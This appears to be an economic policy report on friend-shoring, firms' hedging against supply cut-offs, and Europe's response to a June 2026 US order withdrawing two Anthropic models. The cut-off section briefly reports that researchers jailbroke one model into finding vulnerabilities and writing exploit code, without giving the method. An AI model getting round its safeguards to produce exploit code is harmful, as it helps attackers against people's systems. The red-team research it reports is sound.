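Import shares attribute each product to the last country that worked on it, so they can fall while dependence stays the same. In a hypothetical example, America imports 100 laptops at $500 each, all containing $300 of parts made by Chinese companies. At first China assembles 80 of the laptops and Vietnam 20. If factories then move so that China assembles 30 and Vietnam 70, China's share of these imports falls from 80% to 30%, even though Chinese companies still make the parts for all 100.

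| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops that America buys directly from China | 80% | 30% |
| Share of the laptops' value that comes from China | 92% | 72% |
| Laptops lost if China stops selling to America only | 80 | 30 |
| Laptops lost if China also stops selling parts to Vietnam | 100 | 100 |

Friend-shoring protects America if China's government restricts only direct sales, but not if it also restricts parts that nobody else makes. China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 were designed to go beyond direct sales, since they also covered foreign-made products. Cutting direct dependence by 50 percentage points can therefore help a good deal in a tariff war but not at all against a well-designed export control.

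Caroline Freund and co-authors found in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (2023) that the countries that replaced China in goods subject to American tariffs tended to have close supply links to China. Their own imports from China also grew faster, especially in strategic industries. Alfaro and Chor, also writing in 2023, consider it unclear whether American policy will reduce dependence on supply chains linked to China.

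Alfaro and Chor find that American imports shifted towards goods with more stages of production left before they reach their final buyer, which suggests that some of the later stages returned to American factories. But an American factory that assembles Chinese parts would stop if China withheld them, just as a Vietnamese one would.

Economists can trace the value of parts through several countries with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables take years to compile. When Alfaro and Chor wrote in 2023, the OECD's tables ended in 2018, the year the tariffs began. So governments often judge their friend-shoring by direct import shares, which come out within weeks but make the policy look more successful than it is. Even shares of value can understate dependence on a supplier, because a missing part worth 50 cents can stop a production line.

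### Hedging, tariffs or costs

China's share of imports can fall because companies fear a future cut-off, because a tariff has already made Chinese goods more expensive, or because Chinese wages have risen. Only companies that move because they fear a cut-off are hedging against coercion. An American company that builds a plant in Vietnam may be more afraid of its own government's next tariff than of a Chinese embargo.

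Gravity models largely control for ordinary cost changes. If Chinese wages rise, Chinese goods become more expensive for everyone, and the model's constant for China in that year absorbs the effect. The constant doesn't absorb the effect of a tariff or sanction that applies to one pair of countries, so the model's estimate combines that effect with the effect of hedging.

Comparing Europe with America helps separate these causes. European buyers faced the same Chinese wages as American ones but not the American tariffs, and the Chinese government had coerced several European countries. Airaudo and colleagues find that the euro area kept substantial ties with China, particularly in high technology, while the United States reduced its reliance broadly. When blocs are based on votes up to 2023, euro-area trade with the opposing bloc fell by about 15 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for other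 countries. This difference is only marginally significant and disappears when blocs are defined in any of the other three ways. Still, if rising costs or fear of China had been the main cause, European imports should have shifted much more than they did. However, Chinese exporters who lost American customers may have offered Europeans lower prices, which could also help explain why European imports did not shift more.

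If importers were hedging, they would have reduced their purchases not only of Chinese goods subject to the extra American tariffs but also of untaxed ones, at least those that were hard to replace. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute found that by 2022 American imports of untaxed Chinese goods were well above their level before the trade war. Many of these goods were laptops and phones, for which demand boomed during the pandemic, but cautious buyers would not have increased their purchases this way.

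Prices could provide a sharper test of whether companies switch suppliers for security. Suppose a Chinese part costs $10 and a 25 per cent tariff raises that to $12.50. A company that switches to a Vietnamese part at $12 saves money, so its decision is not evidence that it fears coercion. If it pays $13 for a part of the same quality, the extra 50 cents may be a premium for security. The rising prices of Vietnamese goods could include such premiums, but customs data rarely record quality well enough to identify them.

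The timing also suggests that tariffs caused the shift. China's share of American imports peaked in 2017, the year before the first large tariffs, so importers did not generally move away from China in anticipation of trouble. Many firms hesitated even after the tariffs began. Alfaro and Chor describe a period of "wait and see", and the shift reached goods that depend on detailed contracts and long relationships only between 2021 and 2024. American tariffs on China changed little for most of those years. The later shift may have come because contracts took years to unwind, or because the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine made importers more cautious. After April 2025, trade moved towards countries with lower additional tariffs, as expected if buyers were avoiding tariffs.

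In the bloc studies, too, the shift follows a tariff, a sanction or an attack. When Airaudo and colleagues start the later period in 2019 instead of 2022, they find milder fragmentation between blocs, but early signs of a retreat from non-aligned countries, particularly in high-tech goods. These signs appeared before the invasion of Ukraine but after the American tariffs. The French Treasury's starting point is 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and came under its first large sanctions.

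Investment should reveal companies' expectations better than trade does, since a company that builds a factory has to think about the next ten or twenty years. Gopinath and colleagues found that investment between blocs fell by 20 per cent, while trade fell by 12 per cent. The larger fall in investment is the best sign in these studies that companies were preparing for worse relations, but it is not conclusive because governments were also screening foreign takeovers and subsidising factories at home.

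The trade data are good evidence against a general precautionary retreat from China, but they can't rule out careful hedging in a few goods. If Europe had found new suppliers for every product on Mejean and Rousseaux's strict list, its exposure to coercion would have fallen a great deal, yet the bloc studies would have shown almost no change because those products are such a small part of its imports.

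### Dependence on friends

Friend-shoring assumes that a friendly government will not exploit other countries' dependence on it. American pressure on allies since 2025 has made that assumption much harder to defend. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and the Canadian government withdrew the tax two days later. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat within a week.

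These threats concerned access to American customers, so moving a supply chain out of China did not create the weakness that Trump used. European gas is a closer test of whether changing suppliers creates a new weakness. After 2022, European companies replaced much of their Russian gas with American LNG, and the United States supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's LNG in 2024 and more than half in 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission promised $750 billion of American energy purchases over three years as part of a deal to limit tariffs. Europe's dependence on the American market helped to increase its dependence on American fuel. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of pressure.

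In October 2025 the energy ministers of the United States and Qatar, both now in Pax Silica, warned European leaders that an EU law on companies' environmental and human-rights duties put energy supplies at risk. Neither country withheld gas, and the EU narrowed the law that December, though European companies had lobbied for the same change. The American export order of June 2026 went further than a warning and withdrew two AI models from allies too.

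Keeping a rival as a second supplier can be safer than relying on a friend alone, depending on how likely the friend is to cut off supplies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off supplies over ten years. Losing the whole supply causes a loss of 100, but losing half causes a loss of only 20, because stockpiles and lower consumption can cover part of the gap. Relying on the rival alone then has an expected loss of 10. If the friend's chance of cutting off supplies is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 from relying on the friend alone and about 2.3 from splitting purchases between the two. If the friend's chance is 5 per cent, those losses are 5 and 3.3. The two policies are equal at about 2.7 per cent, so a fairly small loss of trust in the friend can make splitting the better choice.

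Buying from two friends would be safer still. If each has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off supplies, independently of the other, dividing purchases between them costs about 2.2. Yellen did speak of "a large number of trusted countries", but in practice supply has often become more concentrated. Airaudo and colleagues find that import concentration in the euro area rose substantially after the invasion of Ukraine, as buyers lost some of their suppliers.

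American pressure has not kept allies out of American-led supply chains. Of the eight countries that Trump threatened over Greenland, six now belong to Pax Silica, and all of those except Britain joined after the threat. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Netherlands signed in June 2026 despite tension over the MATCH Act, a proposed American law on chipmaking equipment. The signatures may not mean much, since joining is easy and commits members to few purchases. But these governments may also have judged that an ally that sometimes threatens them is still a safer supplier than China. They have some counter-leverage, because American chipmakers cannot produce advanced chips without ASML's machines.

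## Whether firms and households prepare for losses they have not suffered

Governments join alliances such as Pax Silica, but companies do most of the buying. A government that doesn't buy the goods itself can reduce a dependence only if firms change suppliers. The success of de-risking depends partly on how much firms hedge when nobody pays or requires them to.

### Why a firm may prepare too little

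Suppose a carmaker can pay €2 million a year to keep a second magnet supplier ready. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that its present supplier will stop selling, which would cost the carmaker €30 million. The second supplier would save it an expected €1.5 million a year, which is less than the supplier costs, so the carmaker does without. But a stoppage would also cost parts makers, dealers and workers €50 million. Including their losses, the expected saving is €4 million a year, so the country would be better off if the carmaker paid for the second supplier.

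A carmaker that expects a rescue has even less reason to pay for a hedge. If the government would cover half its loss, its own expected saving falls to €0.75 million. Expecting a rescue can be reasonable, since the German government nationalised the gas importer Uniper after Russia reduced deliveries. It is hard to know how many firms count on a rescue, because few would admit it. Some firms have a reason to hedge more, since a carmaker with magnets during a cut-off can win customers from rivals that have none. But until then, it has to compete with rivals whose costs are lower.

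Losses that no single firm takes into account can be large. Essers, Lebastard and Mancini, writing for the European Central Bank, study critical inputs that European firms buy mostly from outside the EU and that are hard to replace, technologically advanced or vital for the green transition. About a third of the EU's imports of these goods came from China in 2022. In their simulation, halving the supply from China-aligned countries reduces Belgium's manufacturing value added by 2.0 per cent. The simulation assumes that firms cannot replace the goods in the short run, which is consistent with earlier business surveys.

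Firms' narrower view also makes them easier to coerce. In the Huawei example, Clayton and colleagues find that the more each firm's departure hurts the others, the more the dominant power gains by pressuring firms instead of their government. But pressuring the government lets the dominant power use a threat to one industry to change what another does.

### What firms report and what they buy

In mid-2026, the ECB asked euro-area firms how they were responding to the war in the Middle East. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB survey finds tighter lending conditions for euro area firms* (2026), 36 per cent were seeking other suppliers of inputs and materials, and 29 per cent other energy suppliers. These firms were reacting to a war that had already begun, and they may not find new suppliers. Their answers also provide little evidence about China.

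In a 2025 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 26 per cent of surveyed members were moving supply chains wholly or partly into China, twice as many as were moving them out or building alternatives elsewhere.

Firms' later answers varied greatly with how much commitment the question required. Over 70 per cent of firms had reviewed their China supply-chain strategy within two years, and of those, 21 per cent planned no significant change and 26 per cent were moving more into China (Zhang, *European Firms in China Reevaluate Their Supply Chain Strategies Amid Drawbacks*, 2026). In a quick Chamber survey answered by 131 companies from 6 to 24 November 2025 (Fatiguso, *China, export controls weigh on foreign companies*), about a third planned to shift sourcing away from China because of its export controls (Bloomberg, *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical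 Goods*, 2025). But in the annual survey of January and February 2026, only 7 per cent were moving production out or setting up alternatives (Dagens PS, *Nu flyttar företagen till Kina*).

The two surveys had different respondents and asked different questions, so the fall from a third to 7 per cent does not show that most firms abandoned their plans. The November survey followed China's new export controls and probably attracted the firms that had suffered most. Nearly 70 per cent of its respondents had overseas plants that depended on Chinese components under the controls, according to The Standard's *China export controls push European firms to move supply chains*. In the 2026 survey, 32 per cent of respondents said the controls had affected them or their suppliers. Even the firms that meant to move were reacting at level 2.

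News reports also differ on how many firms were moving further into China in early 2026. B2B News' *EU firms keep China production despite de-risking pressure* (2026) puts the share at nearly a third, while China Economic Review's *EU chamber chief says Europe becoming more reliant on China* (2026) puts it at 56 per cent. The higher figure may include firms that were also moving some production out. By either figure, far more firms were moving in than were only moving out.

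Cost explains much of this. In the European Chamber's *EURObiz* (2026), 75 per cent of respondents rate their production in China as more efficient than elsewhere. The Chamber's president, Jens Eskelund, calls the use of Chinese supply chains a "survival mechanism" in wallstreet-online's *Zu abhängig von China?*. He says many European firms have at least one Chinese competitor and can offer a better product at a lower price only by using Chinese supply chains.

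Some firms may even see moving production into China as a hedge. The Chamber named stronger supply chains as one of the two main reasons for such moves in 2025. A factory in China that buys Chinese parts can keep serving Chinese customers if tariffs or export controls interrupt trade with Europe. This protects the firm's Chinese business but leaves more of its production under the control of China's government. A firm can therefore hedge by moving production into China while its home government hedges by trying to reduce dependence on China.

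Firms have been more cautious about new investment than about purchases. Huld's *European Business in China* reports that in the 2026 survey a record 14 per cent of firms planned no investment in China, while 94 per cent still considered it important for sourcing. Many had commercial reasons to hold back, such as weak demand and price wars. A firm that builds nothing new in China but keeps buying Chinese parts remains as exposed to an export ban as before.

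The wording of the questions matters too. The Chamber asked, "Has the business environment in China become more politicised in the last year?" The share answering yes fell from 52 to 47 per cent in 2026. A firm that thought the danger equally serious in both years would answer no, so the fall is weak evidence that firms felt safer. The American Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed 368 members in late 2024 and found that about 30 per cent were considering moving production or sourcing elsewhere or had already started. That figure combines the two groups, so it does not show how many had started.

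All these samples consist of firms still operating in China, so they miss companies that have left. Data on the whole EU avoid that bias but support a similar conclusion. Oxford Economics' *The EU hasn’t managed to de-risk its supply chain* (2026) finds modest progress in some areas but no reduction in the EU's supply-chain vulnerabilities. Chinese firms similarly kept buying American chips until export controls stopped them.

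### Reading what managers tell investors

Companies also discuss political pressure in earnings calls, where managers report results to investors. Clayton and colleagues used a language model to search a large collection of company documents for discussions of the effects of tariffs, export controls or financial sanctions. The model found about 30,000 such documents and classified the firms' responses into ten types, such as changing prices, leaving a market or adjusting supply chains.

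Firms often notice a danger before it arrives. Discussion of tariffs rose around Trump's first election in late 2016, more than a year before his large tariffs on China. But China's share of American imports kept rising until 2017, so this early concern did not lead firms in general to buy elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2025, about 60 per cent of American firms expected future tariffs to hurt them, while nearly 15 per cent reported plans to adjust their supply chains that year. Some of the others, such as software companies, may have had few imports to shift to new suppliers.

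These figures show what firms planned rather than what they bought, and an American firm that avoids an American tariff is mostly saving tax. Export controls are more like a supplier cutting off sales, and firms facing them more often reported leaving a market. The method is also poor at finding hedges at level 0. Its first step discards documents that mention no pressure, so it would miss a company that quietly developed a substitute before anyone threatened it, as Huawei did with its "spare tyre" chips.

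### Flood insurance after a flood

American homeowners face a simpler version of the same decision. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so each year they must decide whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, uses this setting to study how people's beliefs about danger change. Flood maps are public and most communities have decades of records, so homeowners should learn fairly little about their risk from a new flood.

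Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community with its level in the year before a flood. His model controls for each community's permanent features and for anything that affected its whole state in a given year. Between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies did not rise before floods. It was 8 per cent higher in the year of a flood and 9 per cent higher a year later, then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

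The 9 per cent is relative to the number of existing policies. If 100 out of 1,000 households had insurance before the flood, 109 had it a year later and 891 still did not. Coverage rose and declined in the same way after a second flood in the same place. Costlier floods did not have a larger effect.

Many people also saw a flood only on local television. American television markets can be very large, and the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did, the number of flood insurance policies rose about a third as much as in flooded communities. The increase was the same near the flood and far from it. It was also no larger when the flooded area had a flood history like the viewers' own, which should have made the news more relevant to them.

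To explain the decline, Gallagher compares two ways of learning. A homeowner who knows of S floods in t years could estimate the yearly chance of a flood as

(S + α) ÷ (t + α + β)

where α and β represent the homeowner's initial belief. Suppose the homeowner uses fifty years of records and gives the initial belief no weight. One more flood then raises the estimate by about 2 percentage points, and about 1.7 of these remain nine years later. Now suppose each year counts only 80 per cent as much as the year after it, so that the record is worth about five years. A flood raises the estimate by about 20 points, but fewer than 3 remain nine years later. The insurance data fit this kind of discounting much better than equal weighting.

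Gallagher finds that population turnover could also produce this pattern, even if nobody forgets past floods. On average, about 5.5 per cent of a county's residents were new each year, and newcomers may know only about floods since they arrived. His direct evidence is mixed. Insurance declined faster in growing communities, but counties with more migration did not respond more strongly to floods.

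Going without insurance may be a reasonable choice for homeowners, because it costs most of them 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected damage and federal aid covers some losses after a disaster. Some aid also requires the recipient to buy flood insurance, so part of the increase in coverage in flooded places may reflect that requirement rather than learning. The requirement can't explain the increase among people who only saw the flood on television.

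The effect does not always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that after one large storm the increase disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but was very persistent just outside it. It may have lasted there because residents learned something new, that the official boundary was a poor guide to their own risk.

### Rare losses in experiments

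Experiments can separate beliefs about danger from the prices, aid and migration that are mixed up with them in the flood data. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) told one group of participants the odds and let another learn them by sampling the outcomes. In one problem, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Taking the certain loss is like paying an insurance premium. Among those told the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who sampled.

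Only 25 people made each version of this choice, and later experiments have often found smaller differences. The difference arises partly because someone who samples a 10 per cent risk seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Similarly, a firm that has bought magnets or AI from one supplier for seven years without trouble may still face a risk it has not seen.

Written odds can also mislead if they cover too short a period. A 1 per cent chance of a flood each year sounds small, but the chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage is about 26 per cent.

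### From households to governments

Governments employ planners and intelligence services to describe dangers that ministers have never experienced. The experiments suggest this should help, since people gave a rare loss more weight when they could read its probability. But information was not enough for homeowners, who had flood maps and still responded to the latest flood. The European Union likewise had lists of its risky imports before China restricted rare earths in 2025.

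Elections push governments towards relief after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American presidential votes with federal disaster spending by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending, and a stockpile of minerals would be even harder to notice. Governments can also neglect preparedness after an epidemic. The American government handed out tens of millions of protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

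Governments, like households, probably respond less to others' losses than to their own. A homeowner who has been flooded is at level 2 and one who saw the flood on television is at level 1, and most of the governments in the paired cases also waited for level 2. But the one-third figure should not carry over to governments, because a government makes a few large decisions and its analysts can ask whether another country's experience is relevant. Poland did this when it planned its gas terminal after Russia cut off its neighbours.

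Hedging only after a loss is more reasonable for governments facing coercion than for homeowners facing floods. Gallagher found no sign that a flood in one year made another more likely in the next. But a supplier that uses coercion once shows that it is willing to, so a second cut-off may be more likely, and a government that hedges only after the first may be learning correctly. If the government made a mistake, it was to ignore a danger it could have seen earlier, or to wait when the substitute takes years to build. Homeowners can buy flood insurance within weeks, so waiting does them little harm unless a flood comes first.

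Governments also face lobbying for or against a hedge, which has no close parallel among homeowners. German companies with investments in Russian gas had reasons to oppose a hedge, while American oil producers profited from import limits that the government justified on national security grounds. The household evidence therefore can't show whether governments as a whole will hedge too little, but it does suggest that support for a hedge will peak after a loss and then decline unless something sustains it.

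Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing policies could keep homeowners insured after the memory of a flood fades. Governments can do something similar by adopting lasting obligations while they are still alarmed. The International Energy Agency's rule on oil stocks, a response to the 1973 shock, still applies half a century later. By contrast, the European Union's benchmarks for raw materials are not binding, so a later government can let them lapse when the alarm has passed.

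## The June 2026 cut-off of American AI models as a test

On 12 June 2026 an American government order cut off customers everywhere, including in Europe, from two AI models. The controls lasted 18 days. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had published a large plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. This timing lets us compare what Europeans did when a cut-off was only a possibility with what they did after one happened.

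### Europe's position before June

The EU depended on foreign suppliers for the most capable AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips in the data centres. Its only company near the frontier was France's Mistral, whose models were behind the best American ones. Three foreign companies controlled over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then stayed there. The EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). It gets almost all of its most advanced chips, including AI chips, from the United States and Asia.

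Losing access to a model on the supplier's own servers would hurt sooner than losing access to new chips. Chips already in a European data centre keep working if their maker stops selling, but the model stops as soon as the supplier switches it off, so its users have a stockpile of zero in the shortage formula.

Some of Europe's most successful AI firms had built their products on such models. Lovable, a Swedish company valued at $6.6 billion, lets people make a website or an app by describing it. According to *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), Lovable sends their requests to models made by Google and by Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. On 4 June, the day after the Commission published its plan, Lovable announced a partnership meant to increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold.

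Before the cut-off, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had imagined an American order of this kind. The European Commission had also warned in its draft law that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision".

Buyers paid little attention. Birchall (2026) reports in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that Anthropic said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 46 per cent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent of respondents said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they chose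 where to run it. The 43 per cent figure is more telling because CUDO Compute has an interest in selling local computing.

A few public bodies had done more. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French one Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved public-sector systems off Microsoft. These hedges replaced search engines and office systems, for which substitutes already existed, but none replaced a frontier model.

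### The technology sovereignty package

The Commission's plan of 3 June proposed two laws, a new Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and included strategies for open-source software and for the use of AI in energy. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce "structural dependencies". American export controls had already kept the most advanced AI chips from China, so for AI alone the package was a level 1 hedge. If one counts all American pressure on Europe, including the threats over Greenland, it was a level 2 reaction.

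It also had a commercial purpose. The Commission wanted to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and European firms would need more computing power even if the US were perfectly reliable.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would bind public bodies when they buy cloud services. Its definition of those services covers AI systems that a provider hosts remotely, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm's analysis, sets out the procedure:

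1. Every two years, each member state assesses how sensitive its public bodies' activities are and assigns them to one of four assurance levels.
2. Every public body must use services of at least level 1, which keep data on infrastructure located in the EU.
3. Activities that matter to public order, such as policing or health care, need a higher level. At level 4 the provider fully controls its software supply chain and no foreign state can interfere.
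4. A body that has to change provider must do so within 12 months, if that is technically possible and doesn't interrupt the service.

A public body could ignore the required level if no approved provider can supply the service, if an earlier tender brought no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The proposal doesn't define "disproportionate".

For innovative services, buyers would also have to give bidders credit for contributing to a European supply chain. The suggested weight is up to 15 points out of 120. Suppose an American bid earns 100 of the other 105 points and a European bid earns 86. If only the European bid gets the 15 extra points, it wins by 101 to 100. If it had earned 84 before the credit, it would still lose, so the credit helps only European firms that are already fairly competitive.

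Level 1 would have given no protection in June, because an American company that runs its model and keeps every file in Frankfurt must still switch the model off when Washington orders it to. Level 4 would protect a hospital only by making it use a different model from the start, which is the same trade-off as in the bank example. Few buyers would make that trade-off. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard.

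The package's funding was less definite than its rules. It aimed at €422 billion of investment, made up of €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes these mostly as mobilisation targets, with public money meant to attract a larger amount of private capital. The main public source would be a proposed fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. When the cut-off came, the hedge had therefore been announced, but the Commission had not confirmed who would pay for it.

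### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems against attack.

The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

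Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

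| Model | Who could use it before the order | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public, for three days | 1 July, worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | From 26 June for some American ones, later for others |
| Opus 4.8 and older Claude models | Customers worldwide | Never withdrawn |

Accounts of when Europe regained access differ mainly because they refer to different models. A German programmer could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only later, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September.

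It's less clear whether ENISA lost anything in June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) says both that Anthropic was still negotiating to give the agency access to Mythos and that the order cut the agency off. The September report describes ENISA as gaining access and doesn't mention access being restored, which better fits the account that negotiations were still under way. If that account is right, the order only delayed ENISA's first access to the model.

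### Whether it was coercion

Economic coercion aims to change a government's or firm's behaviour, but nobody reported an American demand on Europe. The stated reason was national security, and the order applied equally to a Canadian engineer in California and a ministry in Paris. Britain's government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. A government seeking concessions from its allies would normally have told them what it wanted.

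Anthropic disputes the security argument. It tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration code as Fable 5. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models that anybody can download. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 from foreigners kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the cut-off could still have been meant as a precaution even if the security argument was wrong.

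The order looks more like coercion if its target was Anthropic. President Trump had called the company an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and Birchall suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. By the end of June Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, so they don't show how much the pressure achieved.

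European customers were then bystanders to a dispute between an American company and its own government. The motive has limited bearing on whether a government should hedge, because a hospital loses the same service either way, and a supplier state that has used a power for one purpose can use it for another. The trigger levels also count a partial cut-off whatever the reason, so European steps committed after 12 June are level 2 reactions.

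The motive does affect which hedge would work. Counter-leverage, such as Europe's control of advanced lithography machines through ASML, might deter an American government that wants something from Europe, but probably not one that believes a model is dangerous and has to act the same day. A substitute that already works protects against a cut-off in either case.

### A mild test

Fable 5 was cut off three days after its release. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, correctly said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to it, but few of them can have reorganised their work around it in that time. Most could return to the model they had used the week before. Opus 4.8 remained available, as did the models of OpenAI, Google and every other American company.

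Users therefore had to use a slightly older model instead of a new one for less than three weeks. This can't show how a European hospital or bank would manage without any American AI. It also can't show how long a substitute would take to build, since almost nobody needed one before 1 July.

The order showed that the United States would cut off its closest allies without notice and refuse exceptions. That made it much harder for a European official to believe that Washington would never do this. "This is something that we have always known, but never really felt," Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan. Her remark fits the experiments on rare losses.

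A mild loss can warn people without doing much damage. Past cuts to Lithuania's oil and gas supplies were also small compared with Russia's cuts to Europe in 2022, and they helped Lithuania prepare. But a mild loss may persuade people that they can cope, as happened with many buyers of rare earths after 2010. European firms could draw a similar conclusion after regaining access to a model in 18 days.

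### What leaders said and what buyers did

Politicians reacted within days, but none of their statements committed any money. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Many others called for more support for Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion.

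The Commission's most immediate step was to ask for the American models back. Brussels held talks with the White House in June, and by September ENISA had Mythos 5, which European officials had wanted before the order. The EU therefore ended the episode with more access to American AI than it had at the start. It was sensible to want this access because the agency has to defend networks now and no European model could do the same work. But the access also deepened the dependence that the package was supposed to reduce.

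On 30 July the Commission opened a call for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for developing AI. The call is intended to bring together €20 billion of public and private money. This was the most substantial step of the summer, but the cut-off doesn't explain it, because the draft law of 3 June already described the gigafactories as under way. The sites will also need advanced chips, which Europe buys abroad, though delivered chips are harder to switch off than a hosted model.

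The June order affected one supplier, so a European company could easily protect itself against a repeat by signing a contract with a second American one. Lovable already used both Anthropic and Google, but it would lose access to both if Washington restricted all American frontier models. A survey that asked whether firms had added an AI supplier since June would count a second American contract as hedging, although it leaves Europe's dependence on the United States unchanged.

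The chief executive of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, told Birchall that the conversation with customers had changed. But he stood to gain from the change, and conversations with customers don't always lead to orders. Warner said that most executives still put cost and performance first. Both spoke within two weeks of the cut-off, when alarm should have been near its highest.

Spending would be better evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company was already in open conflict with its own government during those months, so customers in general did not treat that conflict as a reason to stay away. These figures stop before the cut-off, so a good test of its effect would compare European with American spending on the same models since July. Both groups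 lost Fable 5, but only the Europeans learned that they could be denied access because of their nationality.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act by December

The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the Act, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft changes on 11 November. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they want common European standards and accredited auditors because they fear that companies would otherwise choose whichever label is easiest to get. Agence Europe reports that the Commission would leave the assessment of sensitive activities to member states. Solier and van Lanschot would replace much of that discretion with a fixed list.

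They would also extend the system to private companies in highly critical sectors such as energy and transport. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, these companies would have to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4, and the rules would apply only to those activities. This would close a large gap, because private firms run much of Europe's essential infrastructure.

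The idea of extending coverage to private companies predates the June cut-off. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published on 3 June, already included measures for essential private firms in its preferred option. Van Lanschot warned that critical systems run on other people's technology and that others can switch them off. "Today a court, tomorrow a ministry, a hospital, a grid operator?" he asked, in Key4biz's Italian report *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. The court was probably the International Criminal Court, whose officials the United States has sanctioned.

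Parliamentary committees were due to discuss the draft on 1 December. A committee vote is planned for mid-March 2027 and a full Parliament vote for April. Parliament and the member governments must then agree on a text. Six months after the cut-off, the Act was not yet law, and nothing in its timetable suggests that the cut-off made lawmakers move faster.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said that the Commission had weakened its buy-European rules under pressure from Washington. If she is right, Europe's dependence on the United States has already made that dependence harder to reduce.

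### Open-weight models as a hedge

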